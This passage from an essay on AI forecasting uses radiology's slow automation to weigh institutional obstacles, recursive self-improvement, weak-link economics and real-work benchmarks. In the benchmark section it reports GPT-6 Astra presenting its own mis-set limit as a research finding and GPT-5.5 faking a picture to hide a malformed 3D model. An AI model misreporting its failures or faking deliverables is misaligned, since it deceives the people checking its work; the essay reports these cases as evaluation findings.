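Liability is an obstacle because people fear that one fault could injure many patients, and because there is no safety record from which to price that risk. Years of safe use would reduce the fear and supply the record. Fees are an obstacle when the people who decide whether to adopt AI would lose income by adopting it, as a radiology practice would if it stopped reading scans.

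These conditions hardly apply inside an AI company that uses its own model to write code and run experiments. It needs no licence for the work, has no patients who could sue, and gains from every hour it saves. Other businesses are somewhere in between. Mousa gives the example of content moderation, where machines make 94 percent of decisions at Facebook and 98 percent at Instagram. Their owner builds the software, decides whether to use it, keeps the savings, and can restore a post removed by mistake. The percentages show how far automation can go in that situation, but not how many moderators lost their jobs, because the company could never have paid people to review so many posts.

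### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that institutions will determine how quickly AI changes society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity, so a "normal" technology can still be important. They argue that a long causal chain separates better AI from its effects on society, and that its benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it.

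*AI as Normal Technology* divides the spread of AI into four stages: new methods, products built on them, early adoption by individuals, and changes to organisations and laws. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate the first three with language models, a code editor that uses one, and individuals who make simple apps with that editor. Each stage has its own speed limit. People usually learn new tools slowly but predictably. The timing of institutional reform is much harder to predict, and some reforms take decades. American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although its drawbacks are obvious.

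Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities advance rapidly, because many of the limits are outside the AI system and it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made fast, while the bottleneck is elsewhere. Radiology fits this pattern well, since radiologists already read most Medicare outpatients' scans the same day.

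They also warn against treating access as use. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. But some obstacles can disappear quickly. Use rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to such a model automatically, so users did not have to learn anything.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, objects that the essay *AI as Normal Technology* looks at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. The essay had pointed out that hospitals and courts mostly use decades-old statistical methods to make predictions about individuals, and that a widely sold program for detecting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project considers such programs outdated, because hospitals had to buy and install them and train staff to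 use them, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot without anyone's permission. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a very different figure from an American Medical Association survey, which found that about 12 percent of doctors used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The two surveys measured different things, and both are out of date. In either case, the doctor still makes the decision. Individual doctors can now use chatbots without going through the hospital's purchasing department, but the rules on who may sign a report still apply.

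### Faster research inside AI companies

The critics' main argument concerns AI laboratories rather than hospitals. If AI can do AI research, better models will produce still better models, a process called recursive self-improvement. The laboratories are lightly regulated, know how to use AI, and can adopt a new model as soon as they have it. They could go from models that help researchers to models that outperform them before most of the economy has its first useful AI tool.

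Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel reasons from mathematics, where AI struggled with school competitions in 2024 but in 2026 took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar reward. AI is best at problems with a clear goal and a way to check the answer. Much of AI research is like this, because a company can train a model with a new method and measure whether it predicts unseen text better. Companies also mostly want methods that work, whereas mathematicians want to understand why they work too.

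Cindy Wu, a reader of Patel's essay, objected that choosing the measure is most of the difficulty, because an AI can learn to score well without getting better at what people care about. In radiology, for example, programs beat doctors on test sets for years without becoming able to do the job. Patel answers that several measures are hard to cheat, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, and that a real improvement in learning shows up on many of them at once. This answer is reasonable for improvements in general learning ability, but less reassuring for abilities that nobody can measure quickly, such as good judgment over several years.

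Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that a "software-only singularity" will happen soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil describes this as AI continuing to improve itself with a fixed stock of computer chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance in the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median estimate for full automation of work is 2040.

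Neither relies on the obstacles that slowed radiology. They disagree about whether research can keep accelerating without many more chips and much more data. Even Erdil's slower estimate is only a few years after a student who enters an American medical school in 2026 would finish training as a radiologist, in 2036 or 2037.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes a position between these two. He expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train AI on many chips. That would make experiments much easier, but he does not expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in kind, because good ideas would become the scarce input. If he is right, automating the engineering would still leave other work in AI research, just as automating image reading leaves radiologists with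 other tasks.

### The economists' weak links

Many economists expect slow effects for a more general reason. Production needs many different tasks, and plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones points out that an ordinary desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that few people in 1970 who foresaw such cheap computing would have predicted that the American economy would just keep growing at 2 percent a year.

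Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how much weak links matter. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Total output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, tasks can't replace each other at all. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The formula gives these factors:

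| Share of the economy automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, roughly the share of software | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33%, about half of all paid work | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited free software would add 2 percent or less to output unless tasks could replace each other fairly easily. If AI became infinitely productive at all work done at a computer, which Jones and Tonetti roughly put at a third of the economy, output would rise by only about a fifth at their preferred value for how easily tasks replace each other. These output gains are a poor guide to job losses, because AI that took over all programming could replace every programmer while adding only 2 percent to GDP.

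The argument stops working when AI automates the last weak links. In the middle column, automating the first half of the economy doubles output, and automating the next 45 percent then multiplies it by ten. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in their review *Explosive growth from AI automation*, also argue that growth comes later when it is harder for one task to replace another. They think slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth if full automation is possible. A long period of modest growth would therefore fit both a future in which weak links always remain and one in which AI is about to remove the last of them.

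In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth depends heavily on how fast automation advances. If automation continues at its historical pace, average income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be without acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer sector, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

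Jones and Tonetti call these figures preliminary, and they estimated which tasks machines had already taken over by asking ChatGPT. A bigger problem here is that they assume new ideas are made from the same mix of goods and services as everything else, so in their model a shortage of kindergarten teachers would hold back AI research as much as childcare. Patel claims that AI research has far fewer weak links than the economy as a whole, and a model built on the opposite assumption can't test that. Still, AI companies depend on the rest of the economy for chips, power stations and buildings, and robots can't yet build most of those unaided.

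Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the economists mostly forecast GDP and the optimists mostly forecast what AI will be able to do. AI could surpass the best scientists in 2030 and GDP could still look fairly ordinary in 2032.

### What has happened in 2026

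The most detailed evidence about AI research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

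The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. And the tasks mostly had clear answers, like the test sets on which radiology programs did well. Still, METR, which had no product to sell, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

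The companies' own figures also point to rapid adoption. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Patel. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. Spending measures how much researchers use AI, not the results they get, and "led" is Anthropic's own category. By the formula used earlier for radiologists, removing 26 percent of the work would raise output by only 35 percent, so AI would also have to speed up much of the remaining work to double the pace.

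Radiology has changed far more slowly. After almost a decade of AI products, few British departments reported less work.

The wider economy looks more like radiology. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of American businesses use AI, and use at work is rising gradually. The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. These figures probably overstate how much work has changed, because a business that uses a chatbot once a fortnight may count the same as one that has reorganised around AI.

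Judging by 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were right that much better models would not quickly transform most workplaces, and their critics were right that AI companies would not wait for other workplaces to catch up. The two sides still disagree about whether faster research will produce AI that can overcome limits outside research. AI as Normal Technology argues that it will not, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

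Faster research also means that AI advances further during any fixed delay. If AI improved twice as fast as before, then during a typical 170-day FDA review it would advance as much as it used to in almost a year. Hospitals could fall further behind the best models even if reviews took no longer.

### Obstacles to AI development itself

The US government has begun to create obstacles for the strongest models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes them. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, after 19 days. OpenAI at first limited the release of a model at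 the government's request.

These delays lasted weeks, whereas review of a radiology product takes months. They also apply to release, so a company that has to wait 30 days before it can sell a model can use it in the meantime to develop the next one.

A company's own safety policy could slow its internal work, although the company can rewrite that policy, whereas a hospital can't waive federal law. Anthropic's policy defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research and AI is plausibly the reason. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

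According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes a much stronger obstacle: pausing progress on the algorithms behind the most advanced AI until security and alignment research are ready for more. Unlike any rule in radiology, this would restrict development directly. It would also require competing companies, and probably countries, to stop together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as showing no clear obstacle to full recursive self-improvement within about a year, unless someone decides to stop it or a bottleneck appears that METR didn't see.

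### Slower benefits do not mean slower dangers

The rules that keep AI from reading scans without a radiologist protect patients from bad software. They don't stop a criminal from using a model to attack a hospital's computers, because a criminal doesn't need FDA clearance, a billing code or malpractice insurance. They also don't restrict what an AI company does with a model internally.

Benefits also depend on how many people use a technology, while some harms require only one user. Suppose 1,000 groups could misuse a model and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of doing so. On average only five will, but the chance that at least one does is more than 99 percent. So discouraging nearly all attackers might not prevent harm, though discouraging nearly all hospitals would greatly limit a technology's use in medicine.

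Jones argues that weak links can even make AI more dangerous. If an economy needs every link to work, it gains little when AI strengthens one but can lose a lot when someone uses AI to break one. AI that is superhuman at software engineering might add only a little to GDP and still let an attacker cripple the financial system.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy AI, which gives society many opportunities to intervene. That is true of products sold to the public, but less true of a developer's internal use, a form of deployment that outsiders can barely observe, as METR's redactions show. Attackers also face practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and expertise, but radiology provides no evidence about how long those would last.

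### Whether competition would wear the obstacles down

An obstacle might not last if those who get around it can take business from everyone else. A software company that refuses to use AI may lose customers to a rival that works faster and charges less. AI companies have an even stronger incentive to use it, since a rival that does research faster could soon have a much better model.

Competition among the makers of AI also speeds up adoption by lowering the price of AI. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) use a mathematical model to show that a monopolist would charge more and so slow the spread of AI. But buyers in the model adopt AI whenever it is cheap enough, and Jackson and Kanik count doctors among the workers it does not replace. An American clinic would still need a doctor to report mammograms even if the program were free.

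In hospitals, competition has had little effect on the main obstacles because they apply to every competitor. No American hospital can undercut its rivals by skipping a signature that Medicare requires of all of them. Hospitals could lobby together to change the law, as Katz proposed in New York, but they have little to gain while AI could replace only their radiologists. If AI could do most of a hospital's work, changing the law could save them many times more. More professions would also stand to lose, and they would have more reason to resist.

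Competition from outside the regulated system may be more important. Patients can already show their scans to a chatbot, and a country with looser rules could offer AI readings to foreigners online. Neither would give an American hospital a valid report, but if people came to trust such readings, regulators would find it harder to defend requiring a doctor. The AI Futures Project adds that very capable AI could help persuade officials to cut red tape. That is speculative, though companies could certainly use AI to write petitions and prepare evidence.

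Some services, such as air traffic control, have no competitors, so old technology can survive there for decades. Elsewhere, competition can use up the gains from AI without producing much of value. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer filings, neither gets ahead and the court has more to read.

The last column of this table is a judgment about AI able to do most human work, or on its way there.

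| Obstacle | Condition it rests on | Likely force against transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose tools | Each question needs its own program | Almost none |
| Poor performance at new sites | AI can't adapt, and checking its answers costs nearly as much as doing the work | Weak in mathematics and software; moderate where mistakes take years to appear |
| People using AI badly | People and AI share each task | Strong at first; weak once AI does whole jobs |
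| Tasks that AI can't do | At least one essential task still needs a person | Strong until AI can do the last of them, then none |
| Approval and licensing | The law requires permission or a qualified person | Strong in medicine and similar services; almost none inside AI companies |
| Liability | Someone can sue, and nobody can price the risk | Moderate, and weaker as a safety record builds up |
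| Fees | Those who decide on adoption would lose income | Moderate in services paid per task; none inside AI companies |
| Growing demand for the work | People want more as it gets cheaper or faster | None; it protects jobs for a time but does not slow AI |
| Limited chips, data and research ideas | Software improvements alone can't sustain faster progress | Possibly strong, but very uncertain |
| Government checks on new models | Officials can act before a model causes harm | So far, weeks of delay to releases and little effect on internal use |

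## What the case teaches about forecasting AI

Anyone predicting that AI will eliminate a job can turn these obstacles into a list of steps. In radiology, AI has to pass the test, work in ordinary hospitals, get permission, come into wide use, reduce the hours of human work, and reduce the number of jobs. In 2016 there was good evidence only that AI would pass the test.

### Multiplying the steps

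Suppose AI has passed the test. The probabilities below are invented, and each is the chance that a step happens if all the earlier ones have.

| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| AI works in ordinary hospitals | 0.9 | 90% |
| Regulators and insurers permit it | 0.7 | 63% |
| Hospitals adopt it widely | 0.5 | 32% |
| It reduces radiologists' hours | 0.5 | 16% |
| It reduces the number of jobs | 0.3 | 5% |

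Each of these steps is plausible, but the chance that all five happen is only about 5 percent. Someone who hears that a program beats radiologists and expects them to lose their jobs is in effect putting that chance close to 100 percent.

A forecast with a date can also fail because the steps take time. If each of the five steps took two years, the first jobs would disappear ten years after AI passed the test, even if every step were certain to happen. Counting from CheXNet in November 2017, that would be late 2027, after both of the dates Hinton gave.

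Different people are also good at judging different steps. The Decoder concludes from Hinton's mistake that AI researchers should avoid sweeping predictions about professions they may not fully understand, but AI researchers were the right people to ask whether AI would pass the test. Hospital managers, insurers and lawyers know more about the later steps, so a forecaster could ask each group only about the step it understands.

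### Why the product can be too low

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People tend to judge each step separately while picturing the AI they already know. But one large gain in capability could make several steps more likely. Much better AI would work in more hospitals, give regulators a stronger reason to change the rules, and save more hours of work.

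Suppose there is a one in five chance of such a gain. The last column averages the two cases, and its first five numbers are the same as before.

| Step | With a large gain | Without one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in ordinary hospitals | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Permitted | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Widely adopted | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Reduces hours | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Reduces jobs | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
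| All five happen | 50% | 2% | 11% |

The true chance is 11 percent, more than twice what the forecaster gets by multiplying the averages. Nearly all of it comes from the case with a large gain, so the forecaster should spend more time estimating how likely that gain is than refining the other numbers.

A chain can also leave out other routes to the same result. Radiologists could lose jobs even if no one permitted autonomous reading, if AI drafts let each of them report twice as many scans. If that route added 5 percentage points, the total would rise from 11 to 16 percent. A sceptic can also make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps, since ten steps that are each 80 percent likely have an 11 percent chance of all happening.

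A forecaster can check the result by also estimating the final outcome directly, before multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps. If the two answers are far apart, the forecaster has either skipped a step in the direct estimate or treated related steps as independent in the multiplication.

### Radiologists as the canary in the coal mine

Mousa argues that if the most extreme predictions about AI and jobs were true, radiologists should have been the canary in the coal mine. Miners took canaries underground because poisonous gas would kill the bird before it killed them. Gans adds that a live canary is good evidence that the air is safe, even though a dead one may have died of something else. Since radiologists are thriving, he thinks people should be more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere, though he calls the signal imperfect.

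Radiologists keeping their jobs is evidence that AI doesn't threaten work like theirs, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to lose their jobs if it did. Someone might have put the chance of such a threat at 50 percent, and radiologists' chance of keeping their jobs without it at 95 percent. If they had only a 10 percent chance of keeping their jobs under the threat, then seeing them keep their jobs should lower the estimate of the threat from 50 to about 10 percent (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95)). But if licensing, Medicare's rules and federal law gave them a 70 percent chance of keeping their jobs even under the threat, the estimate should fall only to 42 percent.

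The higher figure seems more accurate. Radiology's digital images made it an easy target for AI, but few occupations have as much legal protection. A reader of Mousa's essay raised this objection and expected workers without that protection, such as software developers, to fare differently.

As an early indicator of AI's effect on jobs, radiology has also been tested only with the AI of the past decade, most of which answered one question about one kind of scan. Mousa limits her conclusion to the first years of AI in an occupation and accepts that a sharp rise in AI's capabilities could change it.

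One famous case also can't show how often automation forecasts fail. People remember Hinton's remark because he was eminent, confident and wrong. Even if half of the automation forecasts made in 2016 had come true, writers looking for a cautionary tale would have picked one that failed. To learn how often such forecasts fail, someone would have to list them before checking the results. Obermeyer and Emanuel's forecast would count as two entries because they named anatomical pathologists as well as radiologists, though hardly anyone cites the part about pathologists.

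Retelling stretches the case further. The headline on O'Donnell and Jones's commentary sets Hinton's advice against a shortage of technologists, not radiologists.

### Work where machines took over more

By Mousa's figures, people still make about 6 in 100 content moderation decisions at Facebook and 2 in 100 at Instagram. Going from 94 to 98 percent automation would remove two-thirds of the remaining human decisions, while going from 0 to 4 percent would remove only 4 percent of them. If people's work shrinks this way, an occupation could look safe for years and then lose most of its jobs during a final improvement that looks small. The last decisions are probably also the hardest, which would make the drop in jobs less steep.

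Mousa thinks many skilled jobs look more like radiology than like moderation, because they combine varied tasks, high stakes and demand that grows as the work gets cheaper. The point about demand is doubtful even for radiology, because it would require demand to be implausibly sensitive to price. It is more useful to ask whether the law requires a qualified person, whether someone can easily check the result, whether mistakes can be undone, and whether the person who decides to use AI gains from it.

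Commercial translation is a better comparison than moderation because people earned a living from it long before machines could do it, most texts don't legally require a qualified translator, and clients can decide for themselves whether a machine's version is good enough. A forecaster who wants to know what happens to workers without radiology's protections should look at translators' rates and hours.

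### Forecasts that were too cautious

In mathematics, forecasters made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems on which the best models scored under 2 percent. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years. Less than two years later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name had scored 98 percent on Tier 4, an even harder set that Epoch had since added, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

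Tao was estimating whether AI would pass a test, the one step that Hinton got mostly right. Someone who had concluded from radiology that all AI forecasts are too bold would have done even worse on mathematics. The two cases suggest expecting capabilities sooner and their effects on jobs later. This rule deserves only modest weight because it comes from two examples picked with hindsight.

AI's capability also varies between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on an index of mathematical ability, but 164 on a software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, finds that AI matches human experts in some fields where results are easy to check, but needs further advances before it can reliably automate most cognitive work.

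### Measuring work instead of test answers

Many forecasts about AI and jobs start from estimates of "exposure". Under one definition, a task is exposed if AI could double the productivity of the person doing it. According to GovAI's *Predicting AI's Impact on Work*, researchers usually make these estimates by having experts judge written descriptions of tasks, or by applying a set of criteria, without watching AI do the work. Reading scans would probably have scored very high on exposure in 2016.

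*How close is AI to taking my job?*, by Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho, proposes picking tasks that people do regularly at work and checking repeatedly how well AI does them. Ho tried this with his own job in February 2026, and AI failed every task.

In October, Epoch extended the idea to 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each of six models got about the same background information as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

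Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch sets for its staff. They stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

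Epoch published a second round in November, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. So the benchmark scores didn't reflect a large difference in how well the models worked. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

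An average like 82 percent is hard to turn into a forecast, because an employer needs the whole task done properly. If a task has ten requirements and AI has an independent 90 percent chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten only 35 percent of the time. At 98 percent, it meets all ten 82 percent of the time. A modest improvement in quality could therefore turn a tool whose work someone usually has to fix into one that mostly works alone.

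Epoch has already dropped one task, basic chart-making, from the October study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once AI can do them makes progress look slower. If the charts had stayed in with a score of 100 percent, the leaders' average would have been about 68 percent instead of 65.

The study covers only the early steps of the chain. It does not measure how long an employee needs to repair the AI's work, or whether an employee with AI finishes sooner than one without. Epoch is one small organisation that chose and graded its own tasks, and its staff, unlike radiologists, need no licence for work such as publishing a chart. The study also does not show whether AI reduced Epoch's staff. In October, Epoch was still growing and advertising jobs in research and design, two of the areas it had tested.

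A wider test, the Remote Labor Index, uses freelance projects such as architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the share of projects on which the best AI matched or beat the professional rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent in less than a year.

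The Center also tried replacing the human judges with AI. It adjusted the AI judge until its verdicts on older models' projects matched people's, then used it to judge newer models. The AI judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5's 3D model of a redesigned bathroom was malformed, so it used an image generator to fake a picture of the room. A judge who looked only at the picture would have missed this, much as good scores on clean test images hid problems in early radiology programs.

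AI's results vary greatly with the task and the definition of success. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of valuable tasks in fields such as chip design and law, on which the best model scores 12 percent. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper the agents had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of that paper's improvement. Yet METR estimated in an October assessment that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. As in radiology, AI can be a useful assistant long before it can do the whole job, so a forecaster needs separate evidence about each.

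### Three forecasts for 2035

Current forecasts for radiologists mostly concern how many there will be and how good their jobs will be. In July 2026, Beger and two colleagues published three descriptions of the job in 2035. Each of them wrote one independently, using the same template.

| | Korchi: expansion | Beger: concentration | Agten: stratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine scans | AI assists and the radiologist stays in charge | AI drafts and the radiologist validates | AI reports and people audit |
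| Number of radiologists | Grows with demand for scans | Falls | Falls, perhaps only slightly |
| Job security | Strong | Strong for those who remain | Strong at the top, weak for auditors |

Korchi expects AI to make scans more useful, so that demand grows faster than each radiologist's output. Beger expects output to grow faster than demand, with fewer radiologists left, doing harder and more interesting work. Agten expects the profession to split into a small, well-paid group that handles difficult cases and oversees the AI, another group that performs procedures, and a large remote workforce that checks AI reports for little more than a trainee's pay.

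All three expect AI to handle far more routine reading while a radiologist remains accountable. None gives a number for the workforce, which makes the forecasts hard to score. Two of the writers have interests in the outcome. Beger works for GE HealthCare, which sells imaging AI, and Korchi, the optimist, holds shares in 15 companies, several of them in medical imaging. Agten declares no conflicts.

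Whether Korchi's forecast or Beger's proves closer depends largely on how fast caseloads grow and how much reading time AI removes. As a rough calculation, if caseloads keep growing by about 4 percent a year, as they have since 2018, they will be 42 percent larger in 2035 than in 2026. Fewer radiologists would then be needed only if the work per scan fell by more than about 30 percent (1 − 1/1.42). If reading takes up 52 percent of the job, AI would have to remove about 57 percent of reading time to achieve that. If caseloads grew by 2 percent a year, removing about 31 percent would be enough.

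Huang and colleagues measured a 15.5 percent time saving from AI-drafted X-ray reports, so the profession seems more likely to grow than shrink over the next few years. The market-data company MedScout also expects hospitals to respond to the shortage of radiologists by buying AI to increase capacity rather than to replace radiologists (Imaging Technology News, *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook*, 2026). By 2035, however, AI could plausibly cut reading time by more than half if it could report many routine scans alone, in which case Beger's forecast would be the better one.

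Testing Agten's forecast requires different evidence, because the number of radiologists could hold steady while their jobs got worse. A better test would compare the pay of radiologists who read routine scans from home with the pay of subspecialists and radiologists who do procedures.

### What to watch

Four indicators would show whether radiology is moving along the chain. Their thresholds are judgments, except the one for working time, which follows from a calculation.

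| Indicator | Recent position | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Scans reported without a human | Close to none in American radiology; a few certified products in Europe | 10% of one common type of scan across a whole country |
| Radiologist working time per scan | 15.5% less reading time for X-rays in one hospital system | 11% less in total over three years, for the same mix of scans |
| Insurance terms | Some contracts reportedly exclude diagnoses by software alone | Two large malpractice insurers cover autonomous reading for no more than they charge for a radiologist's |
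| Training applications in the United States | About 62 places per 100 applicants for 2026 | More than 80 places per 100 applicants, two years running |

The share of scans reported without a human is the most direct sign that AI is replacing doctors' readings. It should count only scans that no doctor looks at. Certifying an AI system doesn't by itself remove any readings, and doctors still read the scans in a pilot with human review. If AI took the easy scans first, reporting 10 percent of scans without a doctor would save less than 10 percent of reading time.

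AI's effect on jobs depends most on how much working time it saves, and measurements of that saving have to include the time spent checking false alarms. Caseloads growing by 4 percent a year rise by 12.5 percent in three years, so cutting the work per scan by 11 percent would keep total hours level. If reading takes up 52 percent of working time, extending Huang and colleagues' saving to every scan would cut the total by about 8 percent.

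Insurance terms could change before many hospitals adopt autonomous reading, because insurers have to set a price before a hospital takes the risk. But a single insurer might offer cheap cover for publicity, so the threshold requires two insurers. This indicator would be of little use in England, where a state-run scheme pays claims against public hospitals.

Applications for radiology training are the easiest indicator to count but also the easiest to misread, because they reflect what medical students believe about AI, not what it can do. If applications collapsed while working time per scan hardly changed, the shortage of radiologists would probably get worse. Programmes should then try to attract more applicants, and cut places only if working time per scan also fell faster than caseloads grew.
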